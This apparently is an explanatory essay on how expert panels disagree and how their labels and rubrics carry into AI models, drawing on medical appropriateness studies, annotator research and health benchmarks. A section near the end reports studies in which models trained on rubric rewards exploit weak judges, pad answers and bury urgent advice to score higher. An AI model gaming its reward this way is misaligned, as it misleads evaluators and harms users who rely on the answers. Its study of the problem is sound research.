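Shared training can lead experts to make the same mistakes, and so can hiring only candidates who agree with a company's staff. Even without a test, experts select themselves by choosing whether to take part. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) invited English clinicians to join discussion groups about treatments, and only 6.8% took part. The family doctors who came were typical in age and sex, but volunteers may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

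Discussion can also make experts' verdicts depend on one another. In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, 346 family doctors and mental health professionals in 20 groups rated 64 statements about treating chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and back pain. One statement was that cognitive behavioral therapy is a good option for a patient with irritable bowel syndrome who shows signs of depression. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 9, saw how their group had answered, and then rated the statements again in private. Sixteen groups met to discuss the statements before the second rating, and the other four did everything by mail.

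People's second ratings tended to move toward the group's median by about 0.3 points for every point their first rating was away from it. In a group with a median of 5, two members who started at 3 and 7 would move to 3.6 and 6.4. They would seem to agree more, even if neither had learned anything about the treatment.

Some of this movement probably had nothing to do with the group. A person who gives an unusually high rating when tired will tend to give a more ordinary one next time, even when working alone. To measure the group's influence, the researchers would have needed people who rated the statements twice without seeing anyone else's answers.

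The second ratings were also more favorable to treatment. For the study's reference case, a 45-year-old female mental health professional in a mixed group that met, ratings rose by about 0.4 points on average. Ratings from members of the mail-only groups rose 0.15 points less. The groups differed very little in their overall shift once the researchers had accounted for who was in them and how they worked. So if the process itself makes people more favorable to treatment, a second panel that follows the same process will shift the same way, and the replication won't reveal the effect.

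### How a RAND/UCLA panel works

The best evidence on whether a second panel would agree with the first comes from medicine, where researchers have studied the question for decades. In the mid-1980s, the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a method for finding out how often doctors perform operations on people who don't need them. Clinical trials seldom cover a patient's exact combination of symptoms, history and test results, so the method relies on a panel's judgment where trial evidence is missing.

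*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps. Researchers first review the evidence on an operation and write a list of scenarios, usually 200 to 3,000. A typical scenario describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a weakened heart, a very abnormal stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. The researchers then recruit a panel of 7 to 15 doctors, often from names that medical societies suggest. The earliest panels had nine members.

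Each doctor rates every scenario at home on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms of the operation greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. The doctors are to imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital, and to ignore cost. Once they are used to the task, they rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour, or about one every 20 seconds.

The doctors then meet for a day or two. Each receives a sheet with their own ratings and the distribution of everyone's, and a moderator leads a discussion of the scenarios they disagreed on. They might discover, for example, that two of them were picturing different patients. Then each doctor rates the scenarios again individually. The moderator doesn't press them to agree, because the meeting is meant to clear up misunderstandings and leave real disagreements in place.

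An operation is judged appropriate for a scenario if the median of the second ratings is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees, the verdict is uncertain whatever the median. For a panel of nine, disagreement usually means that at least three doctors rated the operation 1 to 3 and at least three rated it 7 to 9. In some studies the doctors also rate whether an appropriate operation is necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it.

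This method is more careful than most labeling for AI models, because the doctors work alone before they meet, rate privately afterwards and can leave a question unresolved. But they aren't fully independent. They all read the same review of the evidence, and Fitch and colleagues advise organizers to avoid domineering people and those known for rigid views on the subject. This probably improves the meetings, but it could also exclude the most committed dissenters.

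### Three panels on the same scenarios

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether the method gives the same results with different doctors. They studied coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart by surgery or with a small balloon, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each procedure, they randomly selected three panels of nine doctors from nominees of the relevant specialty societies, keeping the mix of specialties balanced. The three panels rated the same scenarios separately. Because the selection was random, differences between their results can't be due to one panel having better credentials.

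| Verdict | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularization is inappropriate | 95%, 94% and 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularization is necessary | 93%, 92% and 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 88%, 70% and 74% | 0.51 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same chance-corrected agreement, although the panels gave matching verdicts much more often on the heart procedure. The panels probably didn't often call that procedure inappropriate, so they would have agreed on most scenarios by chance.

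Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's verdicts to the records of patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases judged inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so if one panel's criteria classed 5% of cases as inappropriate, another's might class about 10% that way. The share judged necessary varied by only 20%. The researchers concluded that such criteria may help to compare groups of patients but shouldn't by themselves direct an individual's care. That caution applies to a health chatbot trained on a panel's verdicts, because it would advise individuals.

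Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are most reliable when they have solid evidence, and the evidence was stronger for the heart procedure than for hysterectomy. The raw agreement fits this suggestion, but the nearly equal kappas don't. A better test would have compared the panels' judgments of when each procedure is necessary, but the hysterectomy panels weren't asked that question.

*Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* (Shekelle, 2001), a later analysis of the same panels, estimated how often a panel correctly identifies inappropriate procedures and how often it correctly clears the others. For hysterectomy, the rates were 89% and 86%. For coronary revascularization, they were 68% and 99%.

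These figures have large consequences when most operations are appropriate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hysterectomies are truly inappropriate. The panel would catch 89 of them but would also wrongly label 126 of the other 900 as inappropriate. That makes 215, more than twice the true number. If 100 of 1,000 heart procedures were inappropriate, the panel would label only 77 as inappropriate, 9 of them wrongly. Shekelle concluded that earlier studies had exaggerated the overuse of hysterectomy and underestimated the overuse of coronary revascularization.

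The estimates come from comparing the three panels' verdicts, without data on which patients benefited. A statistical model can infer from the overlapping verdicts which panel is probably mistaken about a scenario, but if all three are mistaken in the same way, it will classify their shared verdict as correct.

### Panels with different specialists

The random draw kept the mix of specialties the same, but changing the mix also changes the verdicts. Fitch and colleagues report that single-specialty panels generally judge a procedure appropriate in more scenarios than mixed panels do. A health model trained on a single specialty's verdicts would therefore probably recommend the procedure more often.

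It isn't obvious which kind of panel a developer should prefer. Surgeons know best what can go wrong in an operation, but other doctors see more of the patients who never had one. Fitch and colleagues also report that ratings in mixed panels consistently vary by specialty, with doctors who perform a procedure rating it highest, those in related specialties next, and primary care doctors lowest.

Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, found that surgeons and other doctors gave different ratings within a single panel of nine. The three vascular surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, at an average of 5.1 across 782 scenarios, while the six other doctors averaged 4.5. On whether surgery was necessary, the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the others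 5.8. The surgeons' ratings were also closer to the guidelines of vascular surgeons' societies, and Herrin and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two groups explains why the panel's verdicts differed so much from those guidelines.

A panel's median can hide such a split. Suppose that three surgeons rate an operation 8 and six other doctors rate it 5. The median is 5, so the verdict is "uncertain". Nobody gave a rating of 1 to 3, so the method doesn't record a disagreement. If two of the other doctors were replaced by surgeons who also rated the operation 8, the median would be 8 and the verdict would be "appropriate". The verdict would change because of who was on the panel, even though no doctor had changed their rating.

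Surgeons favor their own procedure in particular, not just treatment in general. *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) examined a panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries, who rated 842 scenarios. The surgeons rated bypass surgery, which they perform, 0.59 to 0.69 points higher than the cardiologists did, depending on the patient's condition. They rated balloon treatment, which cardiologists perform, 0.64 to 1.22 points lower. Each group may overrate its own procedure, or may know more about how well it works.

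The doctors' countries made less difference. The Spanish panelists rated balloon treatment higher than average for three of the four conditions it treats, but Bernstein and colleagues found no pattern for the other countries. Their study, which they called a pilot, had 13 doctors from five countries, so it could have detected only a large national difference.

Profession also made the largest difference in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment. Before any discussion, family doctors rated cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, but rated antidepressants more favorably. Age and sex had some statistically significant effects, but the researchers thought these were unlikely to matter except at the margin.

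### Matching totals, different verdicts

Two panels can also agree about a set of patients without agreeing about the underlying rules. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compares a panel of eye specialists, a mixed panel that met, and a mixed panel that worked by mail. Each panel rated 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers matched each of 1,020 real operations to the scenario it fitted best.

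| Panel | Real operations judged appropriate | Scenarios judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Eye specialists | 92% | 0.4% |
| Mixed, met in person | 92% | 6.6% |
| Mixed, worked by mail | 70% | 7.3% |

The eye specialists and the mixed panel that met seem to agree about the real operations, while the mail panel differs from both. Across the scenarios, however, the two mixed panels are close together, and the eye specialists hardly ever object to surgery. The real operations involved only 259 of the 2,894 scenarios, and any panel would have refused few of the patients. The eye specialists and the mixed panel that met could therefore disagree about patients who seldom had surgery without affecting the totals for the real operations. Across all the scenarios, the three panels had a weighted kappa of 0.53, about the same as Shekelle and colleagues' panels had for overuse.

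The same thing could happen with a health model. A developer might find that two panels' criteria give almost identical scores on ordinary questions and conclude that it doesn't matter which panel it hired. The difference would appear only when someone asked the kind of question that was rare in the test.

The mail panel's results are harder to interpret. It judged 26% of the real operations uncertain, compared with 7 to 8% for the other two panels. Meeting may resolve doubts, or it may persuade doctors to approve operations they were right to doubt. The two mixed panels also had different members, so the difference may have nothing to do with meeting.

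### When later evidence tested the panels

Agreement between panels matters less if one can find out which panel was right. Fitch and colleagues describe a rare case where this was possible. In 1984, a panel rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a neck artery and prevent a stroke, when there had been only one randomized trial. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. They confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which accounted for about 30% of the operations surgeons were performing, and contradicted none of its ratings.

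This is good evidence that a panel can extrapolate correctly from little research. But it doesn't cover the scenarios that accounted for the other 70% of operations. Researchers can run trials only where they can recruit enough similar patients who are willing to have their treatment chosen at random, so the untested scenarios may include many of the unusual ones, where a panel has less evidence to use.

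Fitch and colleagues also cite a study of patients who needed coronary revascularization by a panel's criteria. Those who had the procedure were less likely to die than those who didn't, after adjustment for other differences between the groups, and reported less chest pain. Doctors chose who had the procedure, so the untreated patients could have been sicker in ways the adjustment missed. Still, the replicated heart panels also agreed more closely on necessity than on any other verdict. When different panels reproduce a verdict and patients treated accordingly do better, a developer has much more reason to train a model on it than if it knows only that one panel agreed.

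### Applying a standard and writing one

The RAND/UCLA replications compare how panels write a standard. Each panel rates when an operation is appropriate, and the researchers then apply those ratings to patients' records. But the replications don't compare how panels would choose the scenarios to rate, which is also part of writing a standard, because every panel received the same list. If the list left out how much pain a patient was in, no panel could make its verdict depend on pain unless its members asked the organizers to change the list.

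Most agreement figures for AI models, including HealthBench's, cover only how an existing standard is applied. Two raters can apply a criterion perfectly even if neither would have included it in the standard.

Suppose one panel decides that a news source is unreliable if a government funds it, and another decides that it is unreliable only if the government controls what it publishes. Raters who follow the same rule would agree perfectly with each other, but they would all reject the BBC under the first rule and all accept it under the second.

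The paper by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, which the evaluation company Forum AI published in October 2026, is unusually explicit about who does each of these jobs. Forum AI wants to turn experts' reasoning into automated judges for medicine, finance, politics and other fields, and has started by judging how chatbots report the news.

The process starts with interviews in which senior practitioners judge chatbots' answers and explain their reasons. Across all its fields, the company's interviewees include former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and executives of large financial institutions. A small group of experts inside the company then condenses the transcripts into draft "editorial standards", deciding which parts of the interviewees' reasoning become rules. The group revises the drafts until outside experts can apply them consistently.

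A different pool of experts applies the standards to a set of answers. For news, two experts who had not helped write the standards labeled each item without seeing the other's choices, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. If a disagreement seems to reflect what the company calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group considers it and takes a majority vote if its members can't agree. Engineers then adjust an automated judge until its verdicts match the resulting labels.

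The standards cover where a chatbot gets its information and whether it takes sides. The table gives the experts' alpha on the items used to adjust the judge and on a separate test set. The last column gives the judge's F1 score on the test set, which measures how well the judge reproduces the settled labels, where 1 is perfect.

| Standard | Experts' alpha, adjustment set | Experts' alpha, test set | Judge's F1 |
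|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled source | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral answer | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean (three categories) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The company aims for an alpha of at least 0.67, and the alpha for political lean was just below that on the test set. State-controlled sources were rare there, so that figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.83.

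These results show that experts who didn't write the standards can usually apply them in the same way. The process is partly designed to produce this agreement, since the company revises the wording when agreement is low. But the results don't show that other experts would have written the same standards. The rule on state control accepts the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR and flags the Russian channel RT, and another panel might have put government-funded broadcasters in a category of their own. Under the neutrality rules, a chatbot fails if it refuses a user's request to argue for a position, but another panel might consider some refusals neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw these lines.

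The company tries to avoid a one-sided panel by recruiting people of different professions and political views, and it has a bipartisan advisory board. It tests candidates on how carefully they reason, not on whether they reach its answers. These precautions should make a shared political leaning less likely. They may do less about habits that senior people in journalism, policy and intelligence share whatever their politics, such as preferring established institutions as sources.

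Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two that coding agents built from a short description of the task, without the experts' standards. The judge with the standards reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on which sources were bad, while the other two reached 0.30 and 0.03. They take this as evidence that experts contribute something a capable model can't work out for itself.

The experts clearly contributed something, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of it was expertise. Their standards defined a bad source as one that was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence. A judge that had never seen this definition would probably do poorly whether it reflected the profession's wisdom or one group's preferences. To find out which it reflected, the company would need a second panel to write its own standards and label the same sources.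 Goldfarb and colleagues say it is still an open question whether equally qualified experts would have produced materially different targets, and they make expanding their network to test this a priority.

### How much scores depend on the rubric

Researchers have measured something similar for rubrics that an AI model writes. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, a November 2026 study from the software company Faros AI, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues had a model read a software project and a description of a problem in it, then write a rubric for a good repair. A second model used the rubric to score each proposed repair from 0 to 1.

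To measure how much the scores varied, the researchers took 400 repairs for 100 problems and had the second model score each repair five times with the same rubric. The repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.020. The researchers then had the first model write three rubrics for each problem from scratch. The standard deviation between rubrics was 0.081, about four times as large.

The order of the repairs also changed with the rubric. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, repeated marking with one rubric scored 0.96, but rankings from different rubrics scored only about 0.74. Ignoring ties, about one pair of repairs in eight changed places when the rubric changed, compared with one in fifty when only the marking was repeated. A developer who checked a judge by running it twice on the same rubric would miss most of this variation.

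The three sets of rubrics were about equally good at telling working repairs from failed ones. With each set, a working repair scored higher than a failed repair for the same problem 82 to 84% of the time. The sets could still disagree about individual repairs and be equally accurate on average, because each could misjudge different repairs.

One model wrote all the rubrics from the same instructions, so they varied only in which criteria it happened to choose and how it weighted them. Two panels of doctors would also bring different training, specialties and ideas of what matters to a patient, which could make their rubrics differ more. But they might also discuss their criteria and remove the more accidental ones, which could make their rubrics differ less. The fourfold difference is therefore not an estimate for human panels. Software tests could show that the model's rubrics were about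 equally accurate, but no such test exists for most of the answers that doctors grade.

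## What a model takes over from the people who labelled its data

Two panels might set different targets and still produce similar models, because training pools thousands of judgments and one doctor's oddities could average out. Those oddities could also remain in the model and reach every user. One way to find out is to train a separate model on each expert's labels and measure how much their outputs differ.

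### Eleven consultants, eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had 11 intensive care consultants (senior specialists) at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow each grade the same 60 patient records from A, fairly stable, to E, severely unstable. Each record contained only six numbers: the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the oxygen level in the air the patient was breathing, the oxygen level in their blood, their blood pressure and their heart rate. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

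The researchers then trained a random forest on each consultant's grades. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each a short series of questions such as whether the heart rate is above 110. All 11 models graded 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the next hour, and half from patients who died within that time.

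The average kappa between two models was 0.255, and pairs ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.48. The models agreed less about patients who were about to leave (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who were about to die (0.267). They had all learned from the same 60 records, so almost all of their disagreement came from the grades.

The grades from consultants 2 and 8 show how a personal habit can carry over to new patients.

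| Who graded | Share of C grades | Share of E grades |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant 2, in Glasgow | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Consultant 2's model, in Bern | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Consultant 8, in Glasgow | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Consultant 8's model, in Bern | 12.5% | 1.5% |

Consultant 2 gave an E six times as often as consultant 8, and consultant 2's model gave an E more than seven times as often as consultant 8's model. The consultants also seem to have looked at different things. For an A, the dose of noradrenaline mattered most to consultant 4 and the patient's oxygen supply to consultant 2.

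Sixty records are very few to learn from. Consultant 8 gave only one patient (1.7%) an E, so that model had a single example of the grade. With thousands of records, the models might have agreed more. A better learning algorithm would probably not have helped much, since two other common types of classifier gave similar results. No consultant graded the same records twice, so some of what the models learned may have been occasion noise rather than lasting differences of judgment.

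The low kappas also exaggerate the disagreement, because they count an A against a B as heavily as an A against an E. In a second test, the researchers averaged each patient's grades over five hours, counting A as 1 and E as 5. They treated an average of 3 or less as a prediction of discharge and 4 or more as a prediction of death. By this measure the models agreed fairly well on patients who died, with Fleiss' kappa rising to 0.579, but much less on those who were discharged, for whom it rose only to 0.294.

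### A senior expert or a majority vote

Developers often settle such disagreements by deferring to a senior expert or by taking a vote. Sylolypavan and colleagues wanted to test whether a "super expert" should decide, but the records were anonymous and they didn't know who was senior. As a substitute for seniority, they used what they call learnability, which is how often a model trained on part of a consultant's grades correctly predicted the rest. It ranged from 50% to 77%. They reasoned that if some consultants were better than others, the models with high learnability should also do best in Bern.

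The correlation between the two was 0.51, which the researchers considered weak. In the five-hour test, it was 0.64 or −0.51, depending on how they turned grades into predictions. They conclude that super experts may not exist in acute care, but learnability can't stand in for expertise here, because a model could perfectly learn the grades of a consultant who uselessly gave every patient a C. With only 11 models, a correlation of 0.51 is also compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

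A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants was correct for 25.4% of the Bern patients. When the researchers used the majority grade of only the consultants whose learnability was above 70%, the figure rose to 43.8%, higher than for almost all the individual models. The researchers recommend leaving out experts whose labels are hard to learn before taking a vote.

However, the test favoured consultants who used the extreme grades, because it accepted only A for patients who were discharged and E for patients who died. A model that gave a B to someone discharged an hour later was marked wrong. A program that gave everyone an A would have scored 50%, more than the improved vote. Consultants 2 and 4 were among the most learnable, and their models recognised the most discharges. The smaller vote may have won because its members gave more As rather than because they were better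 doctors.

Leaving out the consultants whose judgments are hard for a model to learn could also remove the best judge. A consultant who weighs all six numbers together is harder to imitate from 60 examples than one who looks only at the noradrenaline. Sylolypavan and colleagues accept that their dataset was small and unbalanced, and want to repeat the work with more consultants and hospitals.

### Models that recognise their authors

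Text written for a model reflects its writer more than a grade reflects the person who chose it. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using BERT, an early language model, and three collections of test questions written by crowdworkers. In two of the collections, a few people wrote most of the questions. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the questions.

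The researchers first told the model who had written each question. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger collection about whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, the third collection, but that could have been chance. Knowing who wrote a question doesn't teach the model any science, so the model must have gained from knowing the author's habits. For example, some authors might make the correct answer longer than the wrong ones.

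BERT could also often identify who wrote an example from its text alone. It scored 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, at identifying the five people who wrote the most CommonsenseQA examples. It scored below 0.5 on MNLI, where 380 people had written roughly 400,000 examples.

The researchers removed five authors' questions from the training data and tested the model on those questions. They did this for five different groups of authors. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on an equally large random set of questions. On the other two collections, accuracy was lower for only about half of the groups.

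The researchers tested whether the model did worse on new authors because their questions were harder. They took a prolific author whose questions the model had never seen and moved 10 to 30% of those questions into the training data. Accuracy on the author's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model's difficulty on those datasets came mostly from not having learned the author's habits. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

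By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model lost only about three percentage points of accuracy when it predicted the choices of labelers it hadn't trained on. Those labelers mostly compared answers that a model had written. This suggests that a developer should worry more about a small panel that writes target answers than about one that chooses between existing answers, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

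BERT was also weak at these questions, which made an author's habits a useful shortcut. A stronger model that can answer from the science may rely on them less. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tunes newer language models to predict how individual people perceive a text, but that is a different task. A developer would have to repeat the test with new authors to find out whether a specialist model has picked up its authors' habits without being explicitly trained to.

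### Better than its teachers

A model can also make fewer errors than the people who labelled its data. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Trained on correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of new digits. When the researchers replaced half of the training labels with random wrong ones, the error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%.

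This works because the mistakes were spread evenly. Among the training images of a 7, 20% still had the label 7 and about 9% had each of the nine wrong digits, so the correct label was still the most common. If the teacher had instead labelled 80% of the 7s as 1, the network would have learned to do the same. Guan and colleagues say that a network can surpass its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

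Researchers training a network to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs had a practical reason to model each doctor separately. Two eye doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and one doctor grading a photograph twice gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time. Modeling the doctors separately and weighting the predictions reduced the network's error rate from 23.83% to 20.58%. The researchers measured error against the grades of three retina specialists who had discussed their disagreements, and kept those grades out of the training data. The improvement therefore carried over to different experts' judgments, but this doesn't necessarily mean the network's grades were closer to the truth.

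*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when a model that only imitates people can beat all of them. Suppose three experts' answers earn 60, 70 and 80 points on average. A model that copies each of them a third of the time earns 70, so it can't beat the best. But developers can change how a model chooses among possible answers by setting its "temperature". At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to its probability. Near 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

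The researchers tested this on chess, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature near 0, where a model almost always picks the move it rates most likely, the first two played at a rating of around 1500. Weak players may play sensibly for many moves and then blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often a good one.

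The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the stronger players' moves were less varied, and their measurements of common positions support this. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but 1500 players don't resemble 2000 players who make random mistakes, because they mostly share the same gaps in understanding.

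A model can learn well from experts who share a misconception if they write mostly about what they know. In Abreu, Zhang and colleagues' *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), simulated experts wrote sentences about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, a small language model trained on their sentences got more than 80% right. When the experts were given specialties, the model could do well even if their mistakes weren't independent, as long as they wrote more about the subjects they knew than about the ones they had wrong.

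By this reasoning, a developer should send heart questions to cardiologists instead of distributing them at random. But the surgeons and cardiologists on the European panel each favored their own procedure, so sending every question to one specialty would also train the model on that specialty's preference.

### Which mistakes cancel

The earlier example of a doctor who distrusts a drug shows why some errors disappear and others don't. Suppose each grade is the right score plus a leaning of size b that the whole panel shares, pattern noise with variance P (the doctor's own lasting opinions) and occasion noise with variance O (passing errors). If n doctors each grade m similar answers, and a model learns the average, its expected squared error is

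b² + P/n + O/(nm)

This assumes that the doctors' own opinions are independent of one another. Adding doctors reduces the second and third terms, while collecting more answers from the same doctors reduces only the third. Nothing the developer collects from this panel reduces the first term.

The table uses the earlier variances of 0.6 for lasting opinions and 0.4 for passing errors, and the assumption that the whole panel scores long answers half a point too low.

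| Source of the score for a long answer | Shared leaning | Lasting opinions | Passing errors | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, one grade | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Model trained on 100 grades from one doctor | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.85 |
| Model trained on 100 grades from each of nine doctors | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 0.32 |

Even a model trained on one doctor is more accurate than she is, because it doesn't make the mistakes she makes when she is tired. But it reproduces the full effect of her distrust of the drug, much as each Glasgow model reproduced its consultant's idea of an E. The model trained on nine doctors is far more accurate than any of them, and nearly 80% of its remaining error comes from the bias they share. A developer could truthfully say both that this model outperforms doctors and that it has inherited their bias.

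If the developer tests the model against the same nine doctors' average score, the shared leaning won't show up as an error. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes many programs that learn to grade tumors from pathologists' grades and are then tested against other pathologists' grades. In one competition with 10,616 biopsies, the best programs' agreement with specialists scored about 0.86. If pathologists everywhere overrate some kind of tumor, a program that grades it correctly will score lower than one that repeats the mistake. Researchers could detect this by checking which grades better predict whether the cancer returns.

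When a question has no right answer, averaging the experts' answers removes opinions instead of errors. Suppose 60% of a panel would recommend an operation and 40% would wait. At a low temperature, a model trained on their answers recommends the operation almost every time. If only 45% of the profession would recommend it, almost every user gets the minority view, and the model's consistency makes the question look settled.

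### When the target is a rubric

All of this assumes the model is trained to reproduce what the experts would say. Reinforcement learning instead trains it to produce whatever scores highest, which may be something no expert would say.

Under the first doctor's rubric for the serious wound, the short answer earned 5 of 12 points for sending the person to hospital. An answer that explained first aid and offered comfort but never mentioned the hospital would earn the other 7 points. Training on the rubric would favor that answer over the short one, even though the doctor would be appalled by it.

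*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study from September 2026, found something similar in practice. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with rubrics that an AI system had generated. They then scored it for "coverage" on the HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, and for "appropriateness" on the shared consensus criteria.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
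|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |

HealthBench's physicians endorsed both sets of criteria, yet training raised the model's score on one set and halved its score on the other. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. In another answer, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters.

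To see what the rubrics rewarded, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by making both changes.

An automated judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores, and automated judges only roughly match physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and got a score of 0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement with the physicians. But two judges that saw the medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%, so the decline doesn't depend only on how a judge reads the criteria.

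Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already seen this reversal with another model. They separated two possible causes. When the judge was weak, the model learned to exploit its mistakes. By the end of medical training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. With a better judge, they rejected between 15 and 21%.

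But the problem remained even with the better judge. The three stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, and the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered conciseness by almost 3 and factual correctness by 0.85. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something. Experts who can list what a good answer should contain still can't list every way it could become misleading or tedious.

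*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the loss in appropriateness to how points are added up. When the researchers left the wording unchanged but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, appropriateness recovered by 8.9 points, about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered only about 1 point. This is good evidence that adding up points matters, but most of the loss remained, so the gaps in the rubrics probably matter too.

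The training method also mattered. A model that imitated finished answers from the same collection scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than before training. Imitation copies an author's good and bad habits, while a model trained to maximise a score can produce answers unlike anything the experts would have written. A second panel that checked only the rubric might approve every line without seeing the answers that result from training on it.

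### When doctors can't improve the answers

Some models now outscore the doctors whose judgment they are supposed to follow. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes a comparison on HealthBench in which doctors wrote their own answers to some conversations and edited models' answers to others. When doctors edited answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, the edited answers scored higher than the originals, and the answers doctors wrote alone scored lowest. Doctors could no longer improve the answers from the April 2025 models.

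A harder test in 2026 had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version of it for clinicians scored 59.0. OpenAI built both tests and has an interest in the results.

OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, so their scores don't show that they knew less medicine. If one doctor writes the criteria and another writes the answer, the second also loses points for leaving out anything that only the first would have included. A long answer that covers what many different doctors might want has an advantage, so a doctor who cuts it down to the one thing a frightened person needs to read may lower its score even while improving it.

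Still, a model may really be more accurate than a typical doctor, and this changes what a correction is worth. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question of fact the model is right 95% of the time, a doctor is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 77% of the time:

(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 0.77

When a single doctor contradicts the model, the model is probably right, so training it on every such correction would make it worse. But if three doctors who make independent mistakes all contradict the model, they are right about 91% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the model is still probably right. As the model improves, a panel's value depends more on its members' independence.

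This applies only to questions of fact, and not to how much a good night's sleep is worth to the man with arthritis.

Doctors can also be useful without writing better answers than the model. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that its physicians review example answers, describe ideal behaviour and identify ways the model fails. A doctor who notices a dangerous dose can point to a reference that anyone can check, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the doctor is right more often than the model. A description of ideal behaviour is harder to check and depends much more on which doctors the company asked.

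## How to detect a consensus peculiar to one panel

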